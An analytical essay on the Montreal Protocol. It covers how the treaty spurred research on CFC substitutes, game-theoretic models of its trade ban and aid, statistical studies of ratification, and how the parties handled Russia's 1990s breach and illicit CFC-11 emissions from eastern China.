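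Dugoua found about 21 extra patents a year for each substitute from 1988 to 1992, an increase of almost 400 per cent over the earlier average of 5.4. She also found about 13 extra articles a year up to 1995, an increase of more than 500 per cent. The effect on patents became statistically significant in 1989 and the effect on articles in 1990.

These percentages are probably too high, because about 40 per cent of the patents name more than one of the substitutes and are counted once for each. Dugoua's second method avoids this problem by treating all 14 substitutes as a single chemical. It compares them with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of pollutants chosen to match the substitutes' record up to 1985. The increases fall to about 135 per cent for patents (84 more a year) and 177 per cent for articles (49 more a year). When she repeated the test on each pollutant as if the treaty had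 covered it, few showed a rise as large.

She also looked for signs that companies had kept finished inventions secret until the treaty made them valuable. Such companies would have rushed to file before their rivals, so patent filings should have jumped in the months after the treaty was signed in September 1987. Monthly filings rose gradually instead, including those of DuPont and Allied, the two most active companies. But within weeks of the signing, both filed some patents that other inventors later cited heavily, so they probably had a head start on a few technologies.

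Public alarm about the ozone hole may also have been a cause, but it is less likely to explain why patents rose for nearly all of the six substitutes that had only industrial uses, such as large chillers and precision cleaning, where shoppers would not have noticed the difference.

The study gives good reason to think that the substitutes still needed development in 1987. Chemists had known the molecules for decades, but companies had dropped most of their research on them around 1981 because they expected substitutes to cost far more than CFCs and saw little sign of regulation. After 1987, companies had to test the substitutes for toxicity, find ways to make them in bulk and redesign equipment to use them. It is less clear which decision caused the increase, because the estimates combine the effects of the signing, the ratifications, the London and Copenhagen decisions and the national laws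 that followed.

Companies could meet much of the 1987 target cheaply by recycling CFCs and wasting less, but a full phase-out needed new chemicals for refrigerators and air conditioners. Dugoua argues that a modest limit that companies took seriously led them to work on these chemicals, which lowered the expected cost of the next cut and so made it possible for governments to agree to it.

This fits Copenhagen better than London. When the parties met in London in June 1990, the rise in patents had been clear for about a year, and few of those inventions can have been in production. Governments were relying mostly on what they expected industry to achieve. By the Copenhagen meeting in 1992, they had much more evidence. The study measures research rather than prices, so it is an inference that more patents meant cheaper compliance, but a reasonable one because substitutes did turn out cheaper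 than companies had predicted.

### The objection that states are bound without consent

A parliament that ratified the Protocol in 1988 accepted a 50 per cent cut in CFC use. Five years later, an adjustment that the parliament had never voted on legally required its country to stop using CFCs altogether. The government could not opt out of the adjustment in the way that Singapore had opted out of the list of banned products.

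One reply is that the parties have always adjusted by consensus, so no government has had a limit imposed on it over its open opposition. This answers the complaint better for governments than for parliaments. If every government agrees anyway, the main advantage of an adjustment over an amendment is that nobody has to wait for national ratification, which is when a parliament could have refused. Parliaments keep some control because most countries need national rules to enforce the limits, but refusing at that stage would put the country in breach of the treaty.

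The procedure is also limited to changing the amounts and dates for listed chemicals and the ozone-depleting potentials used to weight them. The parties can't use it to add a chemical or rewrite the trade ban. A parliament ratifying the Protocol could see from Article 2(9) what it was delegating. But replacing a 50% cut with a full phase-out was a large change, and probably few legislators in 1988 expected it within five years.

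A state that objects strongly enough can leave the protocol. Under Article 19, a party may give notice once it has been bound by the CFC freeze for four years, and its withdrawal takes effect a year later. A founding developed country, bound by the freeze from July 1989, could have given notice in July 1993 and left in July 1994. It would still have been subject to the first Copenhagen limits when they began in January 1994, but would have avoided the CFC phase-out of 1996.

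A country that left the Protocol would have faced the trade bans on nonparties, and a developing country would also have lost its money from the Multilateral Fund. The right to withdraw is therefore a weak safeguard for a state that depends on trade with the members. Every state belongs to the Protocol today, so none has left for good.

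## Which incentives brought states in: a model and the statistical evidence

A state that leaves the Protocol, or never joins, loses more trade the more members there are. It still has plenty of trading partners if a hundred other states are also outside, but none if it is the only one.

In *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (2000), the economist Scott Barrett describes protecting the ozone layer as a prisoners' dilemma, in which each state does better by not cutting its use of ozone-depleting chemicals, but all are worse off if none of them cuts. A ban on trade with nonparties can turn the decision to join into something more like a coordination game, in which each state wants to do what most of the others are doing.

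### The tipping point

Suppose there are many equal states and that joining costs each of them 3, in any unit, for new chemicals and equipment. Staying out costs a state 6 times the share of states already in, because those are the states that refuse to trade with it. Each state is too small for its own cuts to make a noticeable difference to the ozone layer, and it benefits from everyone else's cuts whether it joins or not. So only the two costs matter. If $s$ is the share of states already in, joining pays when

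$$6s > 3, \quad \text{that is, when } s > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

| Share already in | Cost of staying out | Cost of joining | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 3 | Stay out |
| 40 per cent | 2.4 | 3 | Stay out |
| 60 per cent | 3.6 | 3 | Join |
| Nearly all | 6 | 3 | Join |

The tipping point is 50 per cent membership. If 40 per cent of states are members, each member gains 0.6 by leaving, and every departure increases that gain for the rest, until none remain. If 60 per cent are members, each outsider gains 0.6 by joining, and states keep joining until all are members. Without the ban, states lose nothing by staying out at any level of membership, so they all stay out.

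The same treaty, with the same strict limits, can therefore end up with every state or with none, depending on whether the first half join. Requiring a minimum number of ratifications can get them to join. If the treaty takes effect only once two-thirds of states have ratified, ratifying costs nothing until then, and afterwards it costs 3 while staying out costs 4, so no state can lose by ratifying early. Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg interpret the Protocol's own threshold this way in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (2019). The Protocol's two-thirds, though, was a share of world consumption rather than of states. That share probably matters more in practice, since an exporter of refrigerators cares more about the size of the members' markets than about the number of members.

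### What a payment or a delay adds

Paying each new member 2 cuts the cost of joining from 3 to 1, and the tipping point falls to one-sixth. A ten-year delay also lowers the tipping point, because governments care less about distant costs. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, a cost of 3 in ten years' time is worth $3/1.05^{10}$, or 1.84, today, so the tipping point is 1.84 divided by 6, or about 0.31.

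| Terms offered | Cost of joining today | Tipping point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ban only | 3 | 0.50 |
| Ban and ten-year delay | 1.84 | 0.31 |
| Ban and a payment of 2 | 1 | 0.17 |
| Ban, delay, and a payment of 2 in year ten | 0.61 | 0.10 |

In this example, the delay has the same effect as an immediate payment of 1.16 and costs the donors no money, but it allows ten more years of emissions. The calculation assumes that the cost of joining comes all at once and the trade penalty starts immediately. The result also depends on the government's discount rate. At 10 per cent, the delay would lower the tipping point to 0.19.

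Real states were far from equal. For a large state that makes its own CFCs and sells most of its refrigerators at home, staying out might cost only 2 times the share of other states already in. Even if every other state joins, staying out costs it 2 and joining costs it 3, so the ban alone will never bring it in. With a payment of 2, it joins once half of the others have. The ban still reduces the payment needed. Without the ban, donors would have to pay at least 3, but with it, anything above 1 is enough if nearly every other state has joined. This fits the London bargain of 1990, in which the parties added money to a ban that had not brought in China or India.

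### Who pays, and whether members would enforce the ban

The model so far includes no source for the payment. Suppose that half of the states are donors and that each pays for one recipient. This lowers a recipient's cost of joining from 3 to 1 and raises a donor's from 3 to 5. A donor that leaves a treaty that every state has joined loses 6, more than the 5 it saves, so it stays. If membership falls below five-sixths, it would rather leave. A donor could also remain a member without paying, since the trade ban applies only to nonparties.

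Barrett therefore thinks the payments mainly changed the problem from getting rich countries to cut their own emissions to getting them to pay for cuts in poor countries. He also thinks the payments made the ban fairer, because some countries harmed the ozone layer but had little interest in protecting it.

A ban also hurts the states that impose it, because they lose suppliers and customers too. A later version of Barrett's model, published in 2016, counts this loss on both sides. Ruhr University Bochum's lecture slides *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation* (2021) give the payoffs. There are $N$ countries, and trade between any two of them is worth $g$ to each. Members make a cut of $Y$ at a cost of 1 per unit, and every country gains $b$, which is less than 1, from each unit that anyone cuts. If $z$ other countries have joined,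 the payoffs are

$$\text{inside: } bY(z+1) - g(N-z-1) \qquad \text{outside: } bYz + Y - gz$$

The outsider keeps the $Y$ that a member spends. Setting the two equal shows that joining pays when

$$z > \frac{N-1}{2} + \frac{(1-b)Y}{2g}$$

The threshold is now always more than half of the other countries, because a state that joins has to give up its trade with those still outside. In the earlier example, this would add a cost of $6(1-s)$ to joining and raise the tipping point from one-half to three-quarters. There is no tipping point if the trade at stake, $g(N-1)$, is worth less than the net cost of the cut, $(1-b)Y$, so banning trade in a minor product won't get states to give up a major one.

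Banning trade with nonparties hurts members too. Barrett argues that they would still carry out the threat because a ban prevents leakage, the movement of factories and sales to nonparties. This gives members a reason to impose it even if it persuades no one to join. But leakage doesn't make every threat believable. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008), Barrett warns that punishments usually become less credible as they become more severe, and that blunt trade restrictions used to enforce an unfair treaty could start a trade war.

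*The Decision to Link Trade Agreements to the Supply of Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2022) addresses retaliation directly. It concludes that if countries decide one by one to link trade to a public good, the best they can hope for is a coordination game in which they may well fail to coordinate. Barrett and Dannenberg also tested this in a laboratory. According to the 2019 version of the paper, a single vote was enough in some groups to make everyone play the linked game. In others, the link applied only if a majority voted for it, with the size of the majority set by the tipping point. The majority-vote groups linked less often than the single-vote groups, but they coordinated better and did better overall. The Protocol resembles the majority-vote arrangement, although the laboratory players did not face lobbying from chemical industries.

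### Evidence from ratification dates

Barrett points out that a trade sanction that works never has to be used. He wrote in 2008 that the Protocol's trade restrictions "have not been imposed", a slight overstatement, since the import ban took effect in 1990. But there is little lost trade to measure, so economists have had to infer the ban's effect from which states joined and when.

The simplest evidence of a tipping point is the jump in membership during 1993, the first year of the ban on exports to nonparties. But other changes could also explain the jump. The Multilateral Fund had just become permanent, and the break-up of the Soviet Union, Yugoslavia and Czechoslovakia had created new states that needed to join treaties of every kind.

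Kurt Beron, James Murdoch and Wim Vijverberg (2003), in *Why Cooperate? Public Goods, Economic Power, and the Montreal Protocol*, tested whether each country's decision depended on the decisions of its trading partners. They used a probit model, which estimates how different factors change the probability of a yes-or-no choice, and found little influence. This counts against the idea that big trading partners pushed others into the treaty, but it is a weaker test of Article 4's trade ban, because a country's total trade includes goods the ban did not touch, such as wheat, oil and clothing. A yes-or-no variable also treats a state that joined early the same as one that joined just before the cut-off date.

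In *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation* (2016), Ulrich Wagner used the dates when states joined to estimate how one state's decision affects others. In his model, governments decide in every period whether to participate, and the net benefit of membership grows over time. Economists call the decisions strategic complements if one state's decision makes others join sooner, and strategic substitutes if it makes them wait. Wagner estimated the direction and size of this effect for the Protocol and for two kinds of economic agreement. According to Barrett and Dannenberg, he found that decisions to join the Protocol were strategic complements and that the trade restriction was the reason.

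This is the most direct statistical support for Barrett's theory. Its main weakness is that states also ratify at about the same time when they react to the same event, such as the 1988 finding that CFCs were causing the ozone hole, or the creation of the Fund. Each country has only one ratification date, so separating imitation from a shared cause depends heavily on the model's assumptions about the growing benefits of membership. Wagner's result may be consistent with the 2003 result, because a government could respond to the treaty's overall membership without paying much attention to its largest trading partners.

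*Bandwagon Effects in International Environmental Agreements* (Werth, Russo and Sanches, 2024) estimates a related model from the ratification dates of global environmental treaties between 1980 and 2020. In this model, countries can differ from one another, can leave a treaty, and may be unsure how much they would gain from others' ratification. In the paper's simulations, mechanisms that make each ratification encourage the next can bring a treaty to full membership faster. This result supports the general logic but does not establish that the Protocol's trade ban was such a mechanism.

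Ratification dates are also a noisy measure of what governments wanted. Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman (2023), in *Trade, Emissions, and Environmental Spillover*, give the average delays in years:

| | Developed countries | Article 5 parties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1987 Protocol | 4.67 | 6.93 |
| London Amendment | 4.42 | 7.83 |
| Copenhagen Amendment | 5.43 | 7.92 |

Developing countries took longer to ratify the London Amendment than the original treaty, even though the amendment brought them the Fund. Developed countries took more than four years to ratify an amendment that many of them had pressed for. Slow parliaments and busy ministries probably caused much of the delay. Some states also joined the Protocol so late that they could hardly have ratified the early amendments sooner.

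### Trade agreements and the later amendments

Lundberg and colleagues asked whether other trade interests sped up ratification. They counted 44 regional trade agreements with clauses that require members to control ozone-depleting substances or comply with the Protocol. The first two, including the North American Free Trade Agreement, took effect in 1994. The economists estimated how each additional agreement, and each additional ozone clause, changed a country's chance of ratifying an amendment in a given year if it had not already done so. They left out the 1987 Protocol because most states had joined it before such clauses existed.

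| Amendment | Increase per trade agreement | Further increase per ozone clause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| London, 1990 | 36–45 per cent | 22–30 per cent |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 14–33 per cent | 34–180 per cent |
| Montreal, 1997 | 5–61 per cent | 10–112 per cent |
| Beijing, 1999 | 8–48 per cent | 16–77 per cent |

Each range covers two statistical models. The direction of the effect is the same throughout, but some ranges are so wide that its size is highly uncertain. Ratifying an amendment kept a country's trade in the newly listed chemicals open, which was worth more to a country that was opening its markets anyway. But a government that begins to favor international cooperation may sign trade agreements and environmental treaties in the same years without either causing the other. One of the two models removes fixed differences between countries, but this doesn't account for changes of government.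 And for the London and Copenhagen amendments, the clauses can only have affected countries that were already late.

### Trade restrictions in 647 treaties

If trade restrictions attract members, treaties that contain more of them should attract more members. Morin, Laurens and colleagues tested this on environmental agreements in general in *Using trade provisions to make environmental agreements more dynamic* (2025). The conference version of their paper covers 647 agreements concluded between 1945 and 2015 and counts 48 types of trade provision, 28 that restrict trade and 20 that encourage it. It uses Poisson regression, a method suited to counts, and controls for the age and length of each agreement.

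Each additional type of trade restriction is associated with about 15 per cent more states joining after the treaty takes effect and about 23 per cent more amendments. Provisions that encourage trade show no clear relationship with either. Funding, technical assistance and special treatment for developing countries are also associated with more states joining, so the results don't favour the ban over the other incentives.

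The estimate for new members is fairly fragile. Controlling for the combined population of the original members cuts the effect of the trade restrictions index by nearly half, and the effect is no longer significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Perhaps large founding members both attract others and tend to write trade restrictions into treaties. Governments may also restrict trade mainly when they already expect outsiders to join.

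According to the paper, parties amended the Montreal Protocol 19 times between 1990 and 2018. The Protocol has only five amendments, so the figure apparently includes adjustments. The combined count suits a study of how treaties grow, but it doesn't separate amendments, which need ratification, from adjustments, which don't. The paper contains no new evidence on the Protocol itself.

### Whether strict treaties put states off

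All of this assumes that depth deters participation in the first place. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, tested the assumption on 211 global environmental treaties and protocols. They recorded whether each contained certain features and used a negative binomial regression, another method for counts, to explain how many states had ratified by 2006. The main results, as changes in the expected number of ratifications, were these:

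| Feature | Change |
| --- | --- |
| Specific quantitative targets | −30 per cent |
| Monitoring | No significant effect |
| Enforcement | No significant effect |
| Dispute settlement | +29 per cent |
| Assistance open to all members | +79 per cent |
| Assistance for developing countries | +648 per cent |

Specific targets seem to deter some states from joining, but the effect is modest compared with that of assistance. The study covers only treaties that governments managed to conclude. If the hardest problems never produce a treaty, the deterrent effect of demanding commitments is larger than the study's estimate.

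The figure of 648 per cent is hard to believe as a causal effect. The model predicts 145 ratifications for the Montreal Protocol, but only 19 without assistance to developing countries. Yet more than twenty developing countries had joined by June 1990, before the Fund existed. (The 1987 text did promise to "facilitate" aid, which might count as assistance.) Treaties that offer aid to developing countries are probably also those that the UN promotes to every government, so the model's estimate for aid may include the effect of that promotion.

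We can learn even less about the trade ban from the finding on enforcement. The study records only whether a feature is present, so the Montreal Protocol and the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases, get identical scores on every feature. The model's published coefficients imply about eight ratifications a year for each. The model predicts a higher total for Montreal only because states had about ten more years to ratify it. But the Montreal Protocol threatened outsiders with a loss of trade. Barrett explains that Kyoto's penalty for missing a target was a larger cut in a later period, whose limits the offender could help to negotiate. Bernauer and colleagues accept that much of the enforcement in their sample may exist only on paper. States have little reason to avoid a treaty because of penalties they do not expect to suffer.

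### Whether rich states would have acted anyway

Under another explanation, the trade ban and the Fund mattered much less. Perhaps protecting the ozone layer benefited rich states so much more than it cost them that they would have cut their CFCs without a treaty, and the Protocol merely recorded what they already meant to do.

James Murdoch and Todd Sandler (1997), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good*, studied how much 61 countries cut their CFC emissions between 1986 and 1989, almost entirely before the Protocol's limits applied. Richer countries and those with more political freedom made larger cuts. Murdoch and Sandler argued that we would expect this pattern if each country had cut as much as suited it, and that the treaty may have been more symbolic than cooperative. But governments agreed to the Protocol midway through that period, and companies that expected limits in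 1989 had good reason to start early, so some of the cuts may have been a response to the treaty.

EPA estimates from the time, reproduced in Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), also support the argument. EPA expected the Protocol to bring the United States benefits worth $3,575 billion, in 1985 dollars, at a cost of $21 billion. If the United States applied the limits alone, EPA expected the same cost and benefits of $1,373 billion, or about $65 for every dollar spent. Most of the benefit came from preventing skin cancer deaths over more than a century, so the totals depend on how one values lives far in the future. But even if the benefits of acting alone were overestimated fifty times over, they would still exceed the cost.

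On these numbers, the United States was not in a prisoners' dilemma. But it still had a strong reason to get others to join a treaty, because it would have missed out on about $2,200 billion of the possible benefit by acting alone. Sunstein argues that no nation could make significant progress on the problem alone, especially in the long run.

The case for acting alone is also much weaker for small countries, whose people get only a small part of the benefit of their own cuts. For a country with a hundredth of the American population and the same costs and damage per person, the return on acting alone would fall from $65 to 65 cents for each dollar spent, so the country would do better by free riding. Poor countries would have found it even harder to justify the cost, and ozone loss causes fewer skin cancers among people with darker skin.

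The third piece of evidence is early compliance. Lundberg and colleagues found that for most of the schedules countries were on average below their limits, and that developing countries were cutting before their schedules began. Barrett notes that good compliance may mean only that states sign what they would be happy to do anyway. But many of the developing countries' early cuts came while the Fund was paying for conversion. Trade agreements also mattered. After signing one without an ozone clause, countries used about 980 weighted tonnes more CFCs relative to their limits, though they still complied on average. Agreements with ozone clauses did not have this effect. So the extra cuts were at least partly a response to incentives.

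Another reply is that the treaty itself seems to have helped make later cuts cheap. Dugoua found that research on CFC substitutes rose sharply only after 1987. If so, rich states' willingness to accept a full phase-out by 1996 does not show what they would have done without a treaty. Barrett writes that protecting the ozone layer looks easy only in hindsight, although he concedes that the starting conditions were "unusually favourable". The reply does less to weaken EPA's estimate, because EPA calculated the $21 billion for the limits agreed in 1987 and did so before most of that research had produced results.

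China and India are the hardest cases for the view that states would have acted anyway, because they stayed outside the treaty until the parties had agreed to the Fund. They might have privately intended to cut and been waiting only for the money, but China's CFC production kept growing until 1998, seven years after it joined. If the estimates are right, the United States had good reason to accept the 1987 limits without any threat or payment, and perhaps other large, rich states did too. The estimates do not explain why small states joined, or why China eventually closed its CFC factories.

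## Breaches by members: Russia in the 1990s and CFC-11 from eastern China

A state that joined the Protocol escaped the trade ban even if it later missed its limits. The 1987 text set no penalty for missing them, and Article 8 only required the parties to work out a procedure for handling noncompliance later. *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure* (Victor 1996) recounts that the United States proposed a detailed procedure near the end of the negotiations, but that some Europeans suspected it was a tactic to clutter the agenda. The parties adopted an interim procedure in 1990 and a fuller one in Copenhagen in 1992.

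### How the parties handle a breach

The Ozone Secretariat publishes the current version of the non-compliance procedure, from 1998. Another party can start a case by submitting a complaint with supporting evidence. The Secretariat can also raise a problem it notices in a country's reports, and a party can report itself if it has tried in good faith to comply and failed. After a complaint by another party, the accused has three months to reply, and the case must normally reach the Implementation Committee within six months.

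The committee has ten parties, elected for two years and chosen to represent the different regions. It can gather information inside a country only if that country invites it, and it must look for an "amicable solution". A party involved in a case may join the discussion but cannot help write the recommendation. The committee cannot impose anything, so it sends its recommendation to the annual meeting of all the parties, which decides.

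In 1992 the parties also agreed on an "indicative list" of measures they might take, which Werksman (1996), in *Compliance and Transition*, reproduces:

- item A: assistance, such as money, technology and training
- item B: a caution
- item C: suspension of specific rights under the treaty, including those on trade, production and funding

Patrick Széll, the British lawyer who chaired the group that designed the procedure, explained in a passage the OECD quotes why it was mild. The drafters feared that governments would become defensive if they felt they were on trial, and that the ozone layer would suffer as a result. Victor adds that many developing countries resisted strong penalties for members. They had joined to escape the trade ban without knowing how they would meet their limits, and the treaty did not let them opt out of particular obligations. So the trade ban, which greatly increased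 membership, may have weakened the rules for members.

Until 1994 the committee dealt mostly with missing data. In 1993 it invited nine countries to explain why they had not reported their baseline figures. Six came, and five of them brought the figures or had sent them shortly before. Embarrassment seems to have worked where complying was easy, but in 1995 about half of all parties still had not reported their data for 1993.

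The threat of losing money was more effective. Mauritania risked losing Multilateral Fund support under the 1994 rule on baseline data. It sent its figures in time for the parties to withdraw a draft decision about the country in December 1995, according to UNEP's *Report of the 7th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1995).

### Russia's warning

Russia, one of the largest producers, committed the first serious breach of the limits themselves. The World Bank's *Implementation Completion Report* (2004) estimates that in 1992 Russia consumed 48,929 weighted tonnes of CFCs, halons and the chemicals added in London, about 7 per cent of the world total, and produced 74,513 tonnes, about 10 per cent. It was also the main supplier to its neighbours.

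The Soviet Union joined the Protocol in 1988 as a developed country. Russia ratified the London Amendment in January 1992, within a month of the Soviet Union's dissolution, and so accepted the London deadline of 2000 and a duty to pay into the Fund. Ten months later the Copenhagen adjustment moved the CFC deadline to January 1996. Russia did not ratify the Copenhagen Amendment, but the adjustment bound it anyway.

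Russia met its limits through 1995, mainly because its industry had collapsed. Few factories had converted, so after that it had to restrict its output, import expensive substitutes or break the treaty. It first warned the parties in October 1994. In May 1995 it said in a joint statement with Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland and Ukraine that they would probably fail to comply. Russia wanted the parties to grant it up to five more years. The committee instead treated the statement as a self-report under the non-compliance procedure, and Russia went along.

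Russia argued that the Soviet Union, not Russia, had ratified the Protocol, but this argument was weak because Russia itself had ratified the London Amendment. Russia also called the Soviet collapse *force majeure*, an event that makes it impossible to meet an obligation. Werksman found legal opinion too divided to say whether that argument would have succeeded, and he thinks Russia used it to win sympathy rather than to escape the treaty. Russia had a stronger complaint about fairness, since by some measures it was poorer than Brazil, which could draw on the Fund, while Russia owed the Fund more than $54 million.

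Russia could have given notice and left the protocol. It made its own CFCs, so the ban on exports to nonparties would not have cut off its supply. But it would have lost the right to sell CFCs to developing countries and to sell refrigerators containing CFCs to any member. It would also have angered the rich countries whose help its economy needed.

### The 1995 decision and Russia's objection

On 7 December 1995 the parties adopted UNEP's *Decision VII/18*, which did not extend Russia's deadline. It recommended international aid, to be paid only if Russia settled any problems with the committee. It also allowed Russia to export the chemicals to the developed countries in the Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS), a group of former Soviet republics, provided that those countries did not resell them.

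Permission to sell to some countries implies a ban on selling to others, but the text contains no explicit ban and does not mention direct sales to developing countries. The Philippines had proposed the resale clause on behalf of the developing countries. These countries had a commercial as well as an environmental interest in the matter, because several of them competed with Russia to supply CFCs to the rest.

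Russia objected that these were sanctions against a member that had not yet broken any limit. According to the decision, Russia was in compliance in 1995. Russia also read the indicative list as a sequence in which the parties should try assistance, then a caution, before suspending any rights. It asked for a vote on the disputed paragraphs. The Secretariat replied that when only one party objected, the practice was to adopt the decision by consensus and record the objection. The parties followed that practice.

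Werksman calls this "consensus minus one" and found only one earlier example, a technical reservation by Japan. The parties' record of consensus therefore does not prove that they have never overruled a member. Without a rule of this kind, though, any country in breach could have blocked the decision about itself.

The export limits were fairly mild. From July 1996 Russia exported only to developing countries and members of the CIS, according to UNEP's *Decision IX/31*. This left Russia with access to the biggest legal market for CFCs.

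### Paying Russia to stop

Russia could not get money from the Multilateral Fund because it did not count as a developing country. It turned to the Global Environment Facility (GEF), an international fund for environmental projects, which offered up to $60 million in three instalments. Before approving the second, the GEF asked for the Implementation Committee's opinion and made the money conditional on satisfactory answers to the committee's questions. Russia also delivered its full baseline data only after the committee made this a condition of approving the country's plan.

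The treaty's experts had pointed out that doing nothing might end Russian CFC use faster, since many of the companies would go bankrupt. They advised against this because thousands of people would lose their jobs. The first GEF grants went to companies that used CFCs in aerosols and refrigerators. But the World Bank, which managed the project, found that users were reluctant to switch while Russian CFCs were cheap, and that producers would keep supplying them unless paid to close. It therefore set up a separate scheme, signed in October 1998, to compensate seven producers.

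That November the parties adopted UNEP's *Decision X/26*. Russia's CFC consumption had fallen from 20,990 weighted tonnes in 1995 to 12,345 in 1996, when the limit was zero apart from exempt uses. Russia now promised to consume no more than 6,280 tonnes in 1999 and to end production by June 2000. As long as it kept these promises, the parties would treat it as a member in good standing and support further aid. Otherwise, they would consider measures under item C, possibly including a halt to trade in CFCs and halons.

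Russia then missed its targets for both 1999 and 2000. The World Bank gives its production of ozone-depleting substances as follows:

| Year | Weighted tonnes produced |
| --- | --- |
| 1998 | 14,196 |
| 1999 | 18,778 |
| 2000 | 28,975 |

Output doubled in the two years before the plants closed. The producers may have been building up stocks to sell after the closure, or hoping for more compensation, though the compensation scheme had already been agreed when output rose. The threat of suspension did not stop the increase, and the parties did not carry it out. CFC production ended on 20 December 2000. In UNEP's *Decision XIII/17*, the parties recorded the missed targets, welcomed the closure and recommended that Russia continue its phase-out with international help.

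The seven companies received their money only after inspectors confirmed that the plants were closed, and the World Bank was to monitor the sites for another five years, according to edie's *Russia ends production of ozone depleting substances*. The closures cost $26.2 million, or about $900 for each tonne made in 2000. The GEF's other spending on the project brought the total to about $71 million.

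Russia stopped almost five years late, about the delay it had requested and the parties had refused. The refusal still had some value because it left Russia officially in breach. Russia therefore had to report to the committee every year, and donors could withhold money if its answers were unsatisfactory. They would have had less reason to ask for those answers if the parties had given Russia a new deadline.

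### Article 4A

Russia had planned to recover used CFCs and halons, recycle them and sell them abroad for hard currency. Because the limits did not cover recycled chemicals, exporters could have passed off newly made chemicals as recycled. The parties closed this gap in 1997 with UNEP's *Article 4A*, part of the Montreal Amendment.

The article applies to a party that has taken "all practicable steps" but still makes a chemical for domestic use after the party's phase-out date, other than for agreed essential uses. That party must ban exports of used, recycled and reclaimed stocks of the chemical, except for destruction. The ban doesn't need a committee's recommendation or a meeting's approval. The parties can also apply the non-compliance procedure.

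Article 4A is the closest thing in the treaty to an automatic penalty for members, but it is narrow. It relies on the country in breach to police its own exporters, whereas Article 4 requires every member to refuse to trade with a nonparty. In 2001 Russia was still considering whether to ratify the Montreal Amendment, so Article 4A did not bind it when its factories were making CFCs in breach of the treaty.

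### How scientists detected the CFC-11

Russia told the parties in advance that it would breach the protocol, but nobody reported the next large breach, which involved CFC-11 from eastern China, and scientists found it by measuring the air.

CFC-11 leaves the atmosphere slowly, at about 2 per cent a year. If $B$ is the amount in the air, $\Delta B$ its change over a year and $\tau$ the average time that the gas lasts, emissions are roughly

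$$E = \frac{B}{\tau} + \Delta B$$

Suppose the air holds 5 million tonnes of the gas, which lasts 50 years, so 100,000 tonnes disappear each year. If the total falls by only 45,000 tonnes in a year, somebody must have emitted 55,000. If the fall then slows to 30,000 tonnes, emissions must have risen to 70,000. This assumes the rate of removal has not changed. If it dropped from 2 to 1.9 per cent a year, emissions would be 65,000 tonnes, and the increase would be a third smaller than it appeared.

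In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the decline of CFC-11 in the atmosphere had slowed by about half after 2012. They estimated that annual emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000, or about a quarter. Changes in air movements in the stratosphere might account for up to half of that increase. The gap in concentration between the Northern and Southern Hemispheres had also widened, which suggested a new source in the north. Countries had reported almost no production since 2006, so the scientists suspected that someone was making CFC-11 in secret.

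A few weeks later the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that eighteen companies in ten Chinese provinces had admitted using CFC-11 to make insulating foam. CFC-11 was cheaper than the legal alternatives.

In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues, also in *Nature*, traced much of the increase to eastern China. They used measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, where CFC-11 levels jump when the wind brings polluted air from the mainland. They combined the size of these jumps with models of the air's path to estimate each region's emissions. Eastern China emitted 7,000 (±3,000) tonnes a year more in 2014–17 than in 2008–12, and most of that rise came from around Shandong and Hebei.

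The increase in emissions from eastern China accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise. The rest may have come from China or elsewhere, since large parts of the world have no station close enough to detect it. Emissions also understate production, because most of the CFC-11 used in insulating foam stays there for years.

### China's response and the fall in emissions

The Chinese government inspected foam factories and reported closing illegal production sites, where it seized about 30 tonnes of CFC-11. The increase was thousands of tonnes a year, so the inspectors either missed most of the production or arrived after it had stopped. China also promised stricter enforcement and its own network of monitoring stations.

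Whatever the inspections found, emissions fell quickly. Two studies published in *Nature* in February 2021 estimated the change:

| | Change in yearly emissions | Level in 2019 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| World, 2018 to 2019 | −18,000 tonnes (±6,000) | 52,000 tonnes (±10,000) |
| Eastern China, 2014–17 to 2019 | −10,000 tonnes (±3,000) | 5,000 tonnes (±1,000) |

Both levels were close to or below those of 2008–12. Some damage is still to come, because foam made during the breach will keep leaking CFC-11. The study of eastern China estimated that this foam might hold up to 112,000 tonnes of extra CFC-11.

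Under the treaty, a country's production includes everything its factories make, with or without the government's knowledge, so this production broke China's limit. Lundberg and colleagues describe it as a violation of China's commitments and one of the "unprecedented challenges" to the treaty. But the parties did not bring a formal case against China. In 2018 and 2019 they asked for more information and better monitoring in general decisions.

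The committee works mainly from figures that governments supply, which omit secret production. Without the stations at Gosan and Hateruma, the parties would have known that someone was breaking the treaty but probably not where. Emissions fell soon after the 2018 findings, which suggests that exposure and the Chinese enforcement that followed reduced them when the formal procedure had not.

### Leniency towards members

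A nonparty automatically lost its trade in CFCs unless it could show that it met the limits. Russia, a member, was more than 12,000 tonnes over its limit in 1996, yet it kept its largest export market and received aid. Members that broke the trade ban itself were also treated leniently. Russia exported 70.2 tonnes of HCFCs to a nonparty in 2009, and in UNEP's *Decision XXIII/27* the parties concluded that "no further action is necessary" because Russia had since tightened its controls.

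There is a good reason for the difference. An outsider can end the penalty by joining, whereas a member that loses its trade and its funding has less to lose by leaving, and once it leaves it has no limits and no duty to report. Russia's neighbours depended on it for supplies, so its departure might have taken several of them out too. Keeping it inside the treaty gave the parties five years of reports, a say in its plans and eventually the closure of its plants. Many breaches also come from weak administration or lack of money, which a penalty would make worse. (Developing countries that run short of aid have a separate procedure under Article 5.)

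Critics can reply that this reasoning protects large states most, because the parties most fear their departure. Mauritania nearly lost its funding over missing data, while Russia lost little after missing its deadline and then the targets it had set for itself. China did not face a formal case. But the parties were also patient with the fifteen developing countries that apparently missed the 1999 freeze.

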